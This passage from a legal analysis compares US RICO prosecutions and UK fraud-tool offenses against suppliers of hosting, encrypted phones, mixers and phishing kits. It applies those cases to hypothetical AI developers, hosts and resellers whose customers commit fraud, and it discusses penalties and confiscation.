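American prosecutors have sent people to prison for renting servers to hackers, selling phones to drug traffickers and finding houses for thieves. None of those defendants supplied AI, but some sold ordinary technology in ways an AI supplier could easily copy. Their RICO convictions were for conspiracy under section 1962(d), which most courts apply without the operation-or-management test.

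### Servers for cybercriminals

The closest match to an AI host is a "bulletproof" host, which keeps criminals' servers online when an ordinary host would shut them down. Four men from Russia, Lithuania and Estonia belonged to one such business, which operated from 2008 to 2015. It rented out servers, domain names and internet addresses, which customers used to spread malware and steal banking logins. It advertised on criminal forums that it ignored takedown requests, according to The Record's *Founder of bulletproof hosting provider used by malware gangs gets 5 years*.

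The group paid close attention to complaints. Its members watched the blocklists of addresses linked to crime and moved flagged customers to new servers, which they registered under false or stolen identities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Man Sentenced for Providing ‘Bulletproof Hosting’ for Cybercriminals* says that Aleksandr Grichishkin, who ran the business from day to day, told staff to "resolve" abuse notices by moving the customer's data to "clean" domains and addresses. It also says that Aleksandr Skorodumov, a systems administrator, helped customers get more out of their malware, and that Andrei Skvortsov dealt with important or unhappy clients. Any of them would have found it very hard to claim that they didn't know what the customers were doing.

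All four pleaded guilty to RICO conspiracy in 2021. Pavel Stassi, who handled marketing and used stolen identities to open accounts, got 24 months in prison, Skorodumov got 48 and Grichishkin got 60. Skvortsov was still awaiting sentencing that December, and the department doesn't appear to have announced a sentence since.

Prosecutors seem to have treated the hosting business itself as the enterprise, so they would not have had to show that its customers formed a group.

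In a newer hosting case, federal prosecutors in Ohio announced an indictment in July 2026 of three Russians and two companies in St. Petersburg, Media Land and ML.Cloud. The charges are wire fraud and conspiracies to commit wire fraud, computer fraud and money laundering, but not RICO. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, criminals using the companies' services allegedly targeted 42 victims in 21 states, and losses exceeded $62 million. As in earlier cases, one defendant allegedly advertised on criminal forums, and the companies allegedly gave their clients technical support.

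Prosecutors may have left out RICO because most hacking offenses aren't predicates, or because they saw no need to prove an enterprise and a pattern as well. They could make the same choice with an AI host. The Media Land defendants are presumed innocent, and a trial looks unlikely while they stay in Russia.

### Phones for drug traffickers

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold BlackBerry phones with the microphone, camera and GPS removed and encrypted email added. A six-month subscription cost about $2,000 to $3,000, according to *United States of America v. Ramos*, a case summary by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. A new customer needed a reference from an existing one, and the company didn't record customers' real names. Police sources in three countries knew of no legitimate user.

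Encrypted messaging is lawful and common, so investigators set out to prove what the company knew. Canadian police officers posing as drug traffickers asked whether it was safe to discuss drugs openly on the phones, and a representative told them it was "totally fine". When an officer said an associate had been arrested for drug offenses, an employee remotely wiped the associate's phone. In February 2017, US agents posing as traffickers met the chief executive, Vincent Ramos, in Las Vegas and recorded him admitting that Phantom Secure was built for drug trafficking.

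Ramos had also left written evidence. When a news article reported that the phones had frustrated a murder investigation, he called it "the best verification on what we have been saying all along", according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

He pleaded guilty to RICO conspiracy in October 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Encrypted Communications Company Pleads Guilty to Operating a Criminal Enterprise* (2018) reports that he admitted traffickers had used the phones to distribute at least 450 kilograms of cocaine. In May 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $80 million. He was the first chief executive of a company whom the United States had convicted for knowingly supplying traffickers with encrypted communications. Four alleged associates were still fugitives.

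The undercover method would work well on AI suppliers. An agent could open an account, tell the support staff that the messages are for a romance scam, and ask for help when the model refuses. If an employee helps, prosecutors have evidence that the employee knew the stated purpose and acted deliberately. If a support chatbot helps, the evidence is much weaker, because prosecutors would still need to show that someone at the company knew about the help or intended it.

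### Tornado Cash, a tool with lawful users

Roman Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a mixer: software that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. Some people use it for privacy, but the Lazarus Group, hackers affiliated with North Korea, used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars stolen in 2022.

After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted Storm on August 6, 2025, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but deadlocked on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the two unresolved charges carry a combined maximum of 40 years.

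The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, presented the verdict as a finding that Storm had knowingly moved criminal money. The jurors may have all accepted that he knew about the money but not that he had agreed to help launder it. This is a guess, since juries don't give reasons. If it is right, their disagreement reflects the same gap between knowledge and intent that protects many AI suppliers. The charge on which the jury did agree comes from a law about businesses that transmit money, so it has no obvious equivalent for AI suppliers.

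In September 2025, Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* describes the hearing the following April, where Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. She then asked about merely maintaining it, and told him "You were doing better before you started talking" after he seemed to suggest that this was a crime. He appeared to reason that a mixer hides dirty money better when it also holds a lot of clean money, so even serving honest users could be seen as helping launderers.

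His argument would be alarming for AI companies if a court accepted it, because a reseller that sends thousands of customers' requests through one account also makes each scammer harder to spot. But criminal users blend in with lawful ones on almost any large service, which is a good reason to require separate proof that the operator wanted to help the criminals. The prosecutor's answer about creating the software is more reassuring for developers who publish a model's weights and have no further involvement, though it doesn't bind prosecutors in other cases.

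Storm's lawyers have also cited *Cox* to the judge, the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that an internet provider wasn't liable for its customers' music piracy. A judge's view of how far *Cox* extends to criminal conspiracy would be useful to every AI company. Failla had not ruled by August 25, 2026, when she set a retrial on the unresolved charges for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted an October 2026 start. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, notes that sentencing on the first charge may wait for the retrial.

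Storm complains of a double standard because Chainalysis, which helped the government trace the money, had earned fees in 2022 by helping people withdraw funds privately from Tornado Cash. That has little bearing on Storm's intent, but it supports his claim that legitimate businesses dealt with the service. The politics have also moved in his favor, with Todd Blanche, later the acting attorney general, issuing a memo in 2025 meant to limit prosecutions of mixer developers.

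Other mixer cases have gone better for prosecutors. On the day of the Storm verdict, officials announced that the two founders of Samourai Wallet had pleaded guilty. IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025) says their mixer handled more than $200 million in illegal transactions. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court found that prosecutors had a sufficient link to Washington to try him there and reliable evidence tying him to the mixer. Those findings do not help settle what intent prosecutors must prove when a tool also has lawful users.

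### Services for a single fraud group

Prosecutors have also used RICO against people who worked for one fraud group. The group, which prosecutors call the Social Engineering Enterprise, grew out of friendships on gaming platforms. Its members stole cryptocurrency by phoning people and posing as support staff from companies such as Google. In August 2024 they took more than 4,100 bitcoin from one man in Washington, D.C. Officials have valued the bitcoin at anywhere from about $230 million to $263 million.

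The group divided the work among hackers, people who picked targets, callers, money launderers and burglars, according to The Record's *California man pleads guilty to RICO charges*. Greig's *Scammer behind $245 million crypto heist pleads guilty to RICO charges* (2026) reports that the group's leader, Malone Lam, pleaded guilty to RICO conspiracy on September 8, 2026. He was the 11th of 18 defendants to plead guilty, as KLKN-TV's *Singapore man pleads guilty to orchestrating $240 million bitcoin theft* reports.

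Evan Tangeman turned stolen cryptocurrency into cash and found mansions for the members to rent at $40,000 to $80,000 a month, with false names on the leases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea and Superseding Indictment Announced in Social Engineering Scheme*. He admitted laundering at least $3.5 million. After Lam's arrest, Tangeman told another member to destroy the group's digital devices. The IRS's *California money launderer sentenced in D.C. to 70 months* (2026) reports that Lam had arranged for Tangeman to receive a Lamborghini.

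Tangeman was sentenced to 70 months in prison, more than the leader of the hosting business received. The sentence for the group's burglar, Marlon Ferro, was only eight months longer, according to the IRS's *‘GothFerrari’ sentenced to 78 months in prison* (2026). Another launderer, Kunal Mehta, pleaded guilty to RICO conspiracy and admitted handling at least $25 million, according to the IRS's *Cryptocurrency money launderer pleads guilty to RICO conspiracy* (2025).

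Finding someone a house is normally innocent, as is selling them access to a chatbot. Tangeman was guilty because he knew the rent was paid with stolen money and hid who was living there. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged the Los Angeles real estate agents he worked with. An AI company that sells a crew a standard subscription is more like one of those agents. A freelance engineer who trains a voice model for the crew, knows its members and takes payment in stolen bitcoin is much more like Tangeman.

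### No charges so far against an AI supplier

As of early December 2026, US prosecutors don't appear to have charged any developer, host or reseller of AI over fraud by its customers. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals for members of Storm-2139, the network that resold stolen access to its AI service, but no charges seem to have become public.

The closest cases involve phishing kits. Abdellah Belmili, an Algerian known online as SPOX, allegedly ran two websites that sold stolen financial credentials and custom-built kits imitating major American banks. About $900,000 passed through a cryptocurrency account over three years, according to CyberScoop's *Algerian man charged with running two cybercrime marketplaces*. Spain extradited him on June 18, 2026, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) says the accusations are unproven. A kit built to order for one customer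 would be good evidence of the seller's intent, whether or not it used AI.

In April 2026 the FBI took down W3LL, a phishing kit that cost about $500. Fox 5 Atlanta's *FBI Atlanta takes down global $20M phishing network* reports that a related online store helped sell more than 25,000 compromised accounts between 2019 and 2023. After the store closed, the sellers moved to encrypted messaging apps and renamed the kit. Officials have identified the alleged developer only as G.L.

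The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that the law can't reach these suppliers, because such investigations are slow and often secret. The hosting group pleaded guilty about six years after its business ended. The Media Land investigation took seven years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, and the indictment stayed sealed for 19 months. Scammers have had capable chatbots only since late 2022, so an AI case could well be under way but not yet public. The absence of charges against the large American developers is slightly stronger evidence, because foreign borders and false names don't explain it. Prosecutors know where these companies are and can subpoena their records.

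### What the invented suppliers share with the convicted ones

The hosts and Phantom Secure all sought out criminal customers, helped them evade the police or takedowns, and tailored their help to the crimes. Tangeman didn't need to advertise, but he did the other two things. The hypothetical suppliers share these features to very different degrees.

| Supplier | Sought criminal customers | Helped them evade detection | Gave help suited to the crime |
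|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram seller | Yes, in scammers' groups | Probably, if the face-swap software is for passing identity checks | Yes, with chat scripts and support |
| Reseller | Not openly | Partly, with no identity checks and some stolen keys | No |
| Host | No | Not by keeping the account open | No |
| Developer | No | No | No |

The Telegram seller looks so much like the convicted suppliers that a prosecutor's main problem would be finding the seller.

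A reseller who replaces a buyer's dead key with another stolen one is acting somewhat like the hosting group, which moved customers to clean servers because somebody had linked those customers to crime. But the developer may have canceled the key only because its owner reported it stolen. The resemblance would be much closer if the reseller knew that the developer had blocked the buyer for phishing.

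The host with 40 abuse reports left its customer in place. This helps its defense, because the bulletproof hosts responded to each complaint by helping the customer escape.

These comparisons are a better guide to whom prosecutors will charge than to what a court would decide. The hosts, Ramos, Tangeman and Lam all pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the theory that selling a service made someone part of a racketeering conspiracy. Defendants also plead guilty for reasons unrelated to the theory's strength. Ramos, for instance, got prosecutors to drop a drug-trafficking charge. Some contested cases do back the theory, including *Direct Sales*, on suppliers who encourage a customer's crimes, and *Salinas*, on conspirators who only provide support.

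Storm's case is the most relevant to the developer, because Storm also offered one tool to everyone and argues that criminals' misuse of it doesn't prove intent. The developer has a stronger position in one respect, because it monitors for fraud and eventually closes scammers' accounts.

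## UK offenses and prosecutions for supplying fraud tools

British prosecutors have no equivalent of RICO, but they have sent several sellers of fraud tools to prison. They usually charge the tool and the money separately, using POCA for the money. For the tool, they choose from offenses in three other acts, and they never have to prove that the supplier helped to run anything. These are the main ones in England and Wales:

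| Offense | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud Act 2006, section 6 | Having an article for use in fraud | Intent that somebody will use it for fraud | 5 years |
| Fraud Act 2006, section 7 | Making, adapting, supplying or offering such an article | Knowledge that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intent that somebody use it for fraud | 10 years |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 44 | An act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime | Intent to encourage or assist it | Same as for the crime (10 years for fraud) |
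| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 45 | The same | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will help | The same |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, section 46 | An act capable of encouraging or assisting one or more of several crimes | Belief that at least one will happen and that the act will help | The longest maximum among those crimes |
| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 45 | Taking part in activities that help an organized crime group | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion | 5 years |

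### Software as an article for fraud

A seller commits an offense under section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* by supplying an "article" that it knows is designed or adapted for fraud. One example in the act's official notes is a device that stops an electricity meter from recording all the power used. Section 8 defines "article" to include any program or electronic data, so a phishing kit, a file of scam chat scripts and a cloned voice can qualify.

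Section 7 requires either knowledge or intent. A vendor who knows that a kit is designed for fraud is guilty even if it doesn't care whether anyone uses the kit successfully, whereas in the United States that indifference would often be a defense. Offering the kit is also enough, so an advertisement on Telegram could be an offense by itself, without prosecutors having to find a customer or a victim.

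The developer of a general-purpose model has a good defense to the knowledge version of the offense, because nobody designed the model for fraud. Prosecutors would instead have to prove that the developer intended somebody to use it for fraud. But if an engineer retrains the model on transcripts of successful scams, the result is arguably an article adapted for fraud, and the engineer knows that it has been adapted in this way.

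It is less certain that access to a model on someone else's computers is an article, because the customer receives the model's output but not the program. Prosecutors seem to read "article" broadly. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for illegal TV streaming operation* describes how Craig Austin sold about 1,116 customers access to pirated sport and films. In July 2026 he pleaded guilty to three charges under section 7 and a fourth over the money. He received a 32-month suspended sentence. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether a streaming subscription is an article, but the case suggests that prosecutors would readily treat a subscription to a scam chatbot as one.

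Section 6 covers possession. According to Solicitors Journal, it applies even if somebody else will commit the fraud, so a vendor with an unsold kit on a laptop could be guilty. Prosecutors also use the section against customers. In July 2026, two users of iSpoof, a service for faking phone numbers, were among three people sentenced over a fraud. Both had admitted possessing articles for use in frauds (Regional Organised Crime Unit, 2026).

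### Helping with a crime that the supplier expects

The *Serious Crime Act 2007* covers help of any kind, so it doesn't matter whether a server or a subscription counts as an article. Section 44 requires an intent to encourage or assist the crime, and a supplier doesn't have that intent merely because it could foresee that it would help. Section 45 requires only belief, so a host that believes its customer will defraud people and that its server will help can be guilty even if it doesn't want to help.

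In England, supplying someone while believing that they will commit the crime is close to the definition of the offense. This is the largest difference from American law, where *Smith & Wesson* suggests that knowingly supplying a lawbreaker isn't enough for liability.

Section 46 covers suppliers who expect crimes but don't know which ones. For example, someone who sells stolen identity documents may believe that buyers will use them for bank fraud or illegal working, without knowing which a particular buyer plans.

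A supplier can be guilty even if nobody commits the crime it expected. The supplier can also be anywhere in the world, as long as it knows or believes that the crime might happen at least partly in England or Wales. Online services based in the European Economic Area get some extra protection, because prosecuting them must be a proportionate response to a serious threat to public policy.

A supplier has a defense if it proves that it acted reasonably in the circumstances it knew of, or reasonably believed to exist. The court considers how serious the expected crime was and why the supplier says it acted. A developer that left a scammer's account open for a week at a detective's request would have a strong case, but a hosting company that kept serving a scammer for the fees would not.

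Mass-market services depend heavily on the reasonableness defense. A developer with a million customers will believe that some of them are fraudsters and that its service will help them commit fraud, which sounds much like the offense in section 45 or 46. The developer could reply that each sale is a separate act, and that it doesn't believe any particular sale will help a fraud. That is probably right, but a prosecutor might define the act as running the service. The developer would then have to persuade a jury that running it was reasonable, which shouldn't be difficult if it looks for fraudsters and removes them.

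The Court of Appeal rejected an argument that section 46 was too vague to be compatible with human-rights law, according to LCCSA's *R v (1) OMAR SADIQUE (2) ZAKIR HUSSAIN* (2011). But when the case came back in 2013, the court called these provisions "tortuous", and the House of Commons Justice Committee repeated the word in its *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013).

### Helping an organized crime group

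Section 45 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, often called the participation offense, is the closest offense in English law to a RICO charge. It covers anyone who takes part in activities that they know or reasonably suspect will help an organized crime group. The group must have at least three people acting together to commit crimes with a maximum sentence of at least seven years in prison, which includes fraud. A lone scammer is not such a group, and neither are strangers who rent the same kit but don't act together, however many there are.

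The offense doesn't require the supplier to help direct the group or know any of its members, so the *Reves* defense that protects most American suppliers isn't available. LexisNexis' *Organised crime* explains that one aim of the offense was to discourage people from providing such groups with materials, services and infrastructure. Supplying a server or a stolen AI key fits that description.

"Reasonably suspects" is a stricter standard than suspicion under POCA. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Organised Crime Group* (2019), the accused must actually have suspected that they were helping a group and must have had reasonable grounds for that suspicion. An employee with a baseless hunch is therefore not guilty, though the hunch might be enough under POCA. A careless employee who never noticed the obvious is not guilty either.

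The same guidance says that a deliberate omission can count as taking part, and gives the example of a security guard who intentionally skips checks during a crime. An abuse-desk worker who marks complaints about a scam crew as resolved without opening them, in order to protect the crew, would be very similar, but a worker who merely has 900 unread complaints would not be.

Under the guidance, prosecutors should charge the underlying crime if the evidence supports it, and look first to POCA in money-laundering cases. The guidance recommends the participation offense instead when somebody clearly helped a group but the details of the group's crimes are hard to prove. That could easily describe the case of an AI supplier, whose records show the prompts but rarely identify the victims.

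### LabHost, Holman and iSpoof

In each of the three best-known British cases against suppliers, prosecutors brought a charge over the tool, a charge for helping its users and at least one charge over the proceeds.

| Defendant | Tool | Helping users | Money | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zak Coyne (LabHost) | 1 count of making or supplying articles | 1 count | 1 count of transferring criminal property | 8 years 6 months |
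| Ollie Holman | 2 counts of making or supplying articles | 1 count | 4 counts of transferring, acquiring or possessing it | 7 years |
| Tejay Fletcher (iSpoof) | Making or supplying articles | Encouraging or assisting an offense | Possessing and transferring it | 13 years 4 months |

LabHost rented out fake bank, government and shopping websites for a monthly fee. It described itself as "created for spammers by spammers". Subscribers could choose ready-made pages or ask for custom ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LabHost Phishing Mastermind Sentenced to 8.5 Years* (2025). More than 2,000 people signed up. They defrauded at least a million victims in 91 countries, with losses of over £32 million in the UK and at least £100 million worldwide, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed* (2025).

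Coyne built and ran LabHost, and gave its subscribers technical support over an encrypted messaging service. He received $230,000 in cryptocurrency. The site made about $1.25 million, according to BBC News' *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed* (2025), so most of the money seems to have gone to other people. After closing the site in 2024, police sent 800 of its users a video showing the evidence against them.

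Holman, a university student, sold 1,052 phishing kits through Telegram. The kits imitated 69 banks and other large organizations in 24 countries, with estimated losses of at least £100 million. Police arrested him in October 2023. After that he could hardly claim not to know what his customers were doing, but according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025), he kept supporting and maintaining the kits until police arrested him again seven months later.

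Fletcher's iSpoof let subscribers make their calls appear to come from a bank, so they could talk customers into revealing passwords and PINs. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023) reports losses of more than £43 million in the UK and at least £100 million worldwide. Fletcher and others linked to iSpoof received about £3.2 million from subscriptions, of which he took at least £1.3 million. His sentence is longer than the ten-year maximum for supplying the tool, so the judge must have relied on another charge, such as money laundering, which carries up to 14 years, or imposed consecutive sentences.

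The sentences differed even though the estimated losses were similar in all three cases. Fletcher earned far more than Coyne, and Holman was only 21 when sentenced, which may explain some of the difference.

All three men pleaded guilty, so a case that went to trial tests the law better. Di Li arranged for a student with gambling debts to drive around London with an "SMS blaster", a device that imitates a phone mast and sends scam texts to nearby phones. Li told the jury that the device was for advertising and that he was a middleman for somebody in China. The jury convicted him in March 2026, and he received 48 months for supplying articles for use in fraud, according to the City of London Police. Supplying a device with a conceivable lawful use can therefore lead to a conviction if messages between the supplier and user show its real purpose.

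### British cases involving AI

As of early December 2026, no British prosecutor appears to have charged anyone for supplying an AI tool to fraudsters. The AI cases so far involve people who used AI and money launderers.

Christopher Woolcott used ChatGPT's guidance to create fake documents and identities for a bogus £154 million takeover of Touchstone Exploration, an oil company. He hoped to double the value of his shares, which were worth nearly £70,000, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). Law360's *Amateur Trader Spared Prison Over Fake Oil Biz Takeover Bid* reports that he received a two-year suspended sentence. Any case against OpenAI over this would be very weak because ChatGPT wasn't designed for fraud and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about Woolcott.

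In another case, romance scammers used deepfake technology to make calls in voices that matched the photographs they had sent. McGachy (2026), in *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money*, reports that two men in England each received 27 months for their part, which was mainly moving victims' money through British banks to Ghana. McGachy doesn't say who made the deepfake software. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives and British lawyers. One of them faces extradition from London, according to Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*.

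Prosecutors could charge an AI supplier under existing law. Holman would have been just as guilty if a chatbot had written his 1,052 kits, and someone selling face-swap software for scammers would face the same three kinds of charge.

### How a company becomes guilty

So far, British courts have convicted only individuals for supplying fraud tools. Companies are harder to convict because a person's crime has to be attributed to the company. In the United States, a crime that any employee commits on the job can be enough to convict the employer. British prosecutors traditionally had to show that the offender represented the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant a few people at the top.

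Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes from December 26, 2023 (HSF Kramer, 2026). A company became guilty if a senior manager committed the crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then extended this change to every offense. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and section 250 came into force on June 29. The extension probably matters most for the participation offense, which isn't specifically an economic crime.

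A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organizing the whole or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to do so. Influence matters more than job title, according to Osborne Clarke (2026). The head of trust and safety at an AI company might well qualify, while a reviewer who checks flagged accounts almost certainly doesn't.

This rule seriously limits the effect of POCA's low threshold. In the Leeds example, an employee of the host read a bank's report about two victims before the company accepted another £400. If that employee works on the abuse desk and told nobody, the company probably committed no offense, because no senior manager suspected anything. In a five-person company where the founder reads the complaints, the founder's suspicion is enough. The rule also makes it hard to combine one employee's suspicion with another's acceptance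 of the money, since a senior manager must commit the whole offense.

So British law requires less guilty knowledge than US law, but fewer people's knowledge counts against a company. A large host could therefore benefit from keeping complaints away from its managers. A manager who set up the system for that purpose would presumably already suspect fraud, but an organizational chart alone would not prove it.

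The 2026 act also covers foreign companies. It exempts conduct that happens entirely outside the UK, but only if the company wouldn't be guilty had the conduct been its own. This exemption might not help an American developer whose head of safety, in California, knowingly keeps serving a scammer who targets people in Leeds. The *Serious Crime Act 2007* applies to suppliers anywhere if they believe the crime might happen in England, so the developer could be guilty in its own right.

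If a company commits a Fraud Act offense with a director's consent or connivance, the director is also guilty of it.

### Failing to prevent an associate's fraud

Under an offense in force since September 1, 2025, a large organization is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew about the fraud. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable prevention measures, or if it was reasonable to have none, according to EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud*. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and a balance sheet above £18 million, according to Comsure's *Joint SFO-CPS Corporate Prosecution Guidance on “FAILURE TO PREVENT FRAUD” OFFENCE* (2025).

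Ordinary customers aren't associates of the company whose product they buy. A scammer with a £20 subscription doesn't act for the developer and wants the victim's money for himself.

A reseller that signs up customers on the developer's behalf and earns commission could be an associated person. If its salesman knowingly helps a crew defraud people so that the crew keeps paying the developer, he may be aiding a fraud partly for the developer's benefit, and the developer would need to show what it had done to supervise its resellers. A company that buys access wholesale and sells it under its own name looks much more like a customer. Someone selling stolen keys doesn't act for the developer.

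Nobody had reported a prosecution or a negotiated settlement under this offense by August 2026, according to Trowers & Hamlins (2026). Prosecutors may often prefer the senior-manager rule. Clifford Chance (2026) points out that this rule doesn't require them to show an intended benefit to the company and lets them choose from a wider range of offenses.

### New duties for AI services

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services. They can impose duties concerning fraudulent advertisements and the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include several kinds of fraud. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by December 31, 2026, unless they have already published draft regulations. These duties could matter more to the host and the developer than any offense described above, because a regulator wouldn't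 have to prove that a manager believed or suspected anything.

Parliament has gone further with SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards and can send scam texts in bulk. The same act makes it an offense to possess or supply one without a legitimate reason. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) introduces guidance on lawful uses, although the ban was not yet in force in July, according to DWF (2026). A similar ban might work for software that defeats banks' face checks, because few people have an honest use for it, but would make no sense for general-purpose models, which have hundreds of millions of honest users.

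### Charging the four suppliers in England

The Telegram seller is guilty under section 7 as soon as it offers the package to scammers in England, if it knows the scripts are for fraud. Prosecutors don't have to tie the seller to a particular crew, which is the worst problem with a US conspiracy charge. They would probably add a charge under section 45 or 46 of the 2007 act for the customer support, as in Holman's case, and a laundering charge if they can trace the fees to victims.

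The reseller may also be guilty under section 7. A stolen key is electronic data, and anyone who uses it falsely implies that they have permission. The Fraud Act covers false representations made to a machine, so the buyer may commit fraud just by logging in. A reseller who sells keys for that purpose is supplying articles for use in fraud, much as Austin did with pirated television. The reseller is not liable for its buyers' romance scams unless it believed or reasonably suspected that they were happening.

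The host could face greater legal risk in England than anywhere in the United States. If a senior manager read the better reports among the 40 and believed them, each further month of service could be an offense under section 45 of the 2007 act. If the manager only thought the reports might well be true, prosecutors could still charge the participation offense, provided the customer is a criminal group of three or more people. Renting out the same machine on the same terms as before is not a defense to either charge.

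The developer's liability depends mainly on who in the company knew about the scam. If a junior reviewer confirmed it on day 2 and the case then sat in a queue, the company probably isn't guilty. If the head of safety saw the confirmation and left the account open until day 30, the company may have to prove that the delay was reasonable. A note from day 3 reading "keep open, tracing linked accounts" would be strong evidence of that. The participation offense has a narrower defense, because the developer would have to prove that its help was necessary for preventing or detecting crime, which would be hard to do for a four-week period.

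## What suppliers stand to lose, and whether it deters them

A racketeering conviction could cost an AI supplier hundreds of times what a scammer paid it, while a British confiscation order usually takes little more than the payment itself. Neither does much to deter a seller the police can't find. Studies of comparable services suggest that closing them reduces crime for weeks rather than years.

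### American penalties

RICO's maximum prison term is 20 years, or life if an underlying crime carries a life sentence, which wire fraud doesn't. Suppliers have received much shorter sentences, from two years for a member of the bulletproof hosting business to nine years for the head of Phantom Secure.

A company can't go to prison, so its main worry is money. Suppose a crew pays a supplier $500 a month for a year and steals $3 million in that time, and a court finds that the supplier joined the crew's conspiracy. These are the most it could owe:

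| Sanction | What it measures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture of proceeds | What the supplier received | $6,000 |
| Restitution | What the victims lost | $3 million |
| Fine | Up to twice what the victims lost | $6 million |
| Private RICO suits | Three times what the victims lost | $9 million plus attorney's fees |

Victims can't collect twice for the same loss, so the total would be lower than the sum of the rows.

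A supplier that runs its own criminal business can lose much more through forfeiture than one that joins a customer's conspiracy. Section 1963 of Title 18 (govinfo, *Criminal penalties*) requires a convicted defendant to forfeit any interest in the enterprise as well as the proceeds. If prosecutors charge the Telegram seller's own business as the enterprise, a convicted seller loses the whole business. A host that joined a customer's conspiracy owns no share of the customer's enterprise, so it forfeits only its fees.

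A judge can also freeze forfeitable property before trial. If the defendant has hidden the proceeds or moved them abroad, the judge must order the defendant to forfeit other property of the same value.

### The limit in *Honeycutt*

Many courts used to make each conspirator liable for everything the conspiracy earned. The Supreme Court rejected this for drug cases in *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017). Terry Honeycutt managed sales at his brother's hardware store in Tennessee, which made about $270,000 in profit from an iodine product that customers were using to make methamphetamine. His brother agreed to forfeit $200,000, and the government wanted the remaining $69,751.98 from Terry, who had earned only his salary. The justices held that Terry owed nothing, because a defendant forfeits only what he himself obtained. In their example, a student who earns $3,600 delivering marijuana for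 a grower who makes $3 million forfeits only the $3,600.

Lower courts have had to decide whether this limit applies beyond drug cases. In *USA v. Ylli Gjeli* (2017), a racketeering case about loan sharking and gambling, the Third Circuit sent back an order that had made two men jointly liable for more than $5 million. In *United States v. Elias* (2025), the Second Circuit canceled a $10,000 forfeiture order against a getaway driver who never received any of the loot from a robbery. That order rested on a general statute covering the proceeds of many crimes.

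The Sixth and Eighth Circuits don't apply the limit to that general statute because it lacks the words "the person obtained", which appear in the drug law. RICO's forfeiture provision also contains those words, so even those two courts' reasoning supports applying the limit to racketeering. The limit protects a defendant less if he actually held the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Time Is Time, but Money Is Money*, the First Circuit refused to apply *Honeycutt* to a man who didn't dispute that he had possessed or controlled the funds.

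The supplier in the table would forfeit $6,000 if *Honeycutt* applies and $3 million if it doesn't. *Honeycutt* doesn't limit the amounts in the other rows. As the Second Circuit explained, restitution compensates victims for their losses, whether or not the defendant gained anything.

### Confiscation in the United Kingdom

Under Part 2 of POCA, a court works out how much a convicted defendant benefited from crime and orders him to pay that amount, or less if he shows he doesn't have enough. The benefit generally means what he received, without deducting what he spent on the crime.

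The UK Supreme Court limited confiscation orders in *R v Waya* (2012). Waya had lied about his earnings to get a mortgage covering 60% of the price of a London flat. The Court of Appeal ordered him to pay £1.1 million, which was 60% of the flat's current value, even though he had since repaid the loan. The Supreme Court cut this to £392,400, or roughly 60% of the increase in the flat's value, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2012). Two justices thought even this was too much, because Waya had gained only a cheaper loan. Inner Temple Library's *Regina v Waya* (2012) summarizes the principle that confiscation removes the proceeds of crime and isn't an extra fine, so a disproportionate order would breach the defendant's right to property.

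Confiscation becomes much harsher when a court finds that the defendant has a "criminal lifestyle". The court must then assume that everything he received in the previous six years came from crime, unless he shows otherwise or the assumption would create a serious risk of injustice. Some offenses trigger this finding automatically, and these have long included the laundering offenses in sections 327 and 328 of POCA, though not section 329. The Leeds host could therefore face the assumption after a conviction for transferring one £400 fee, but could easily rebut it with six years of invoices. A reseller that took cryptocurrency from anonymous customers would have no records to show the court. It could lose all its income as a result, even though the lack of records also protects it from knowing about fraud.

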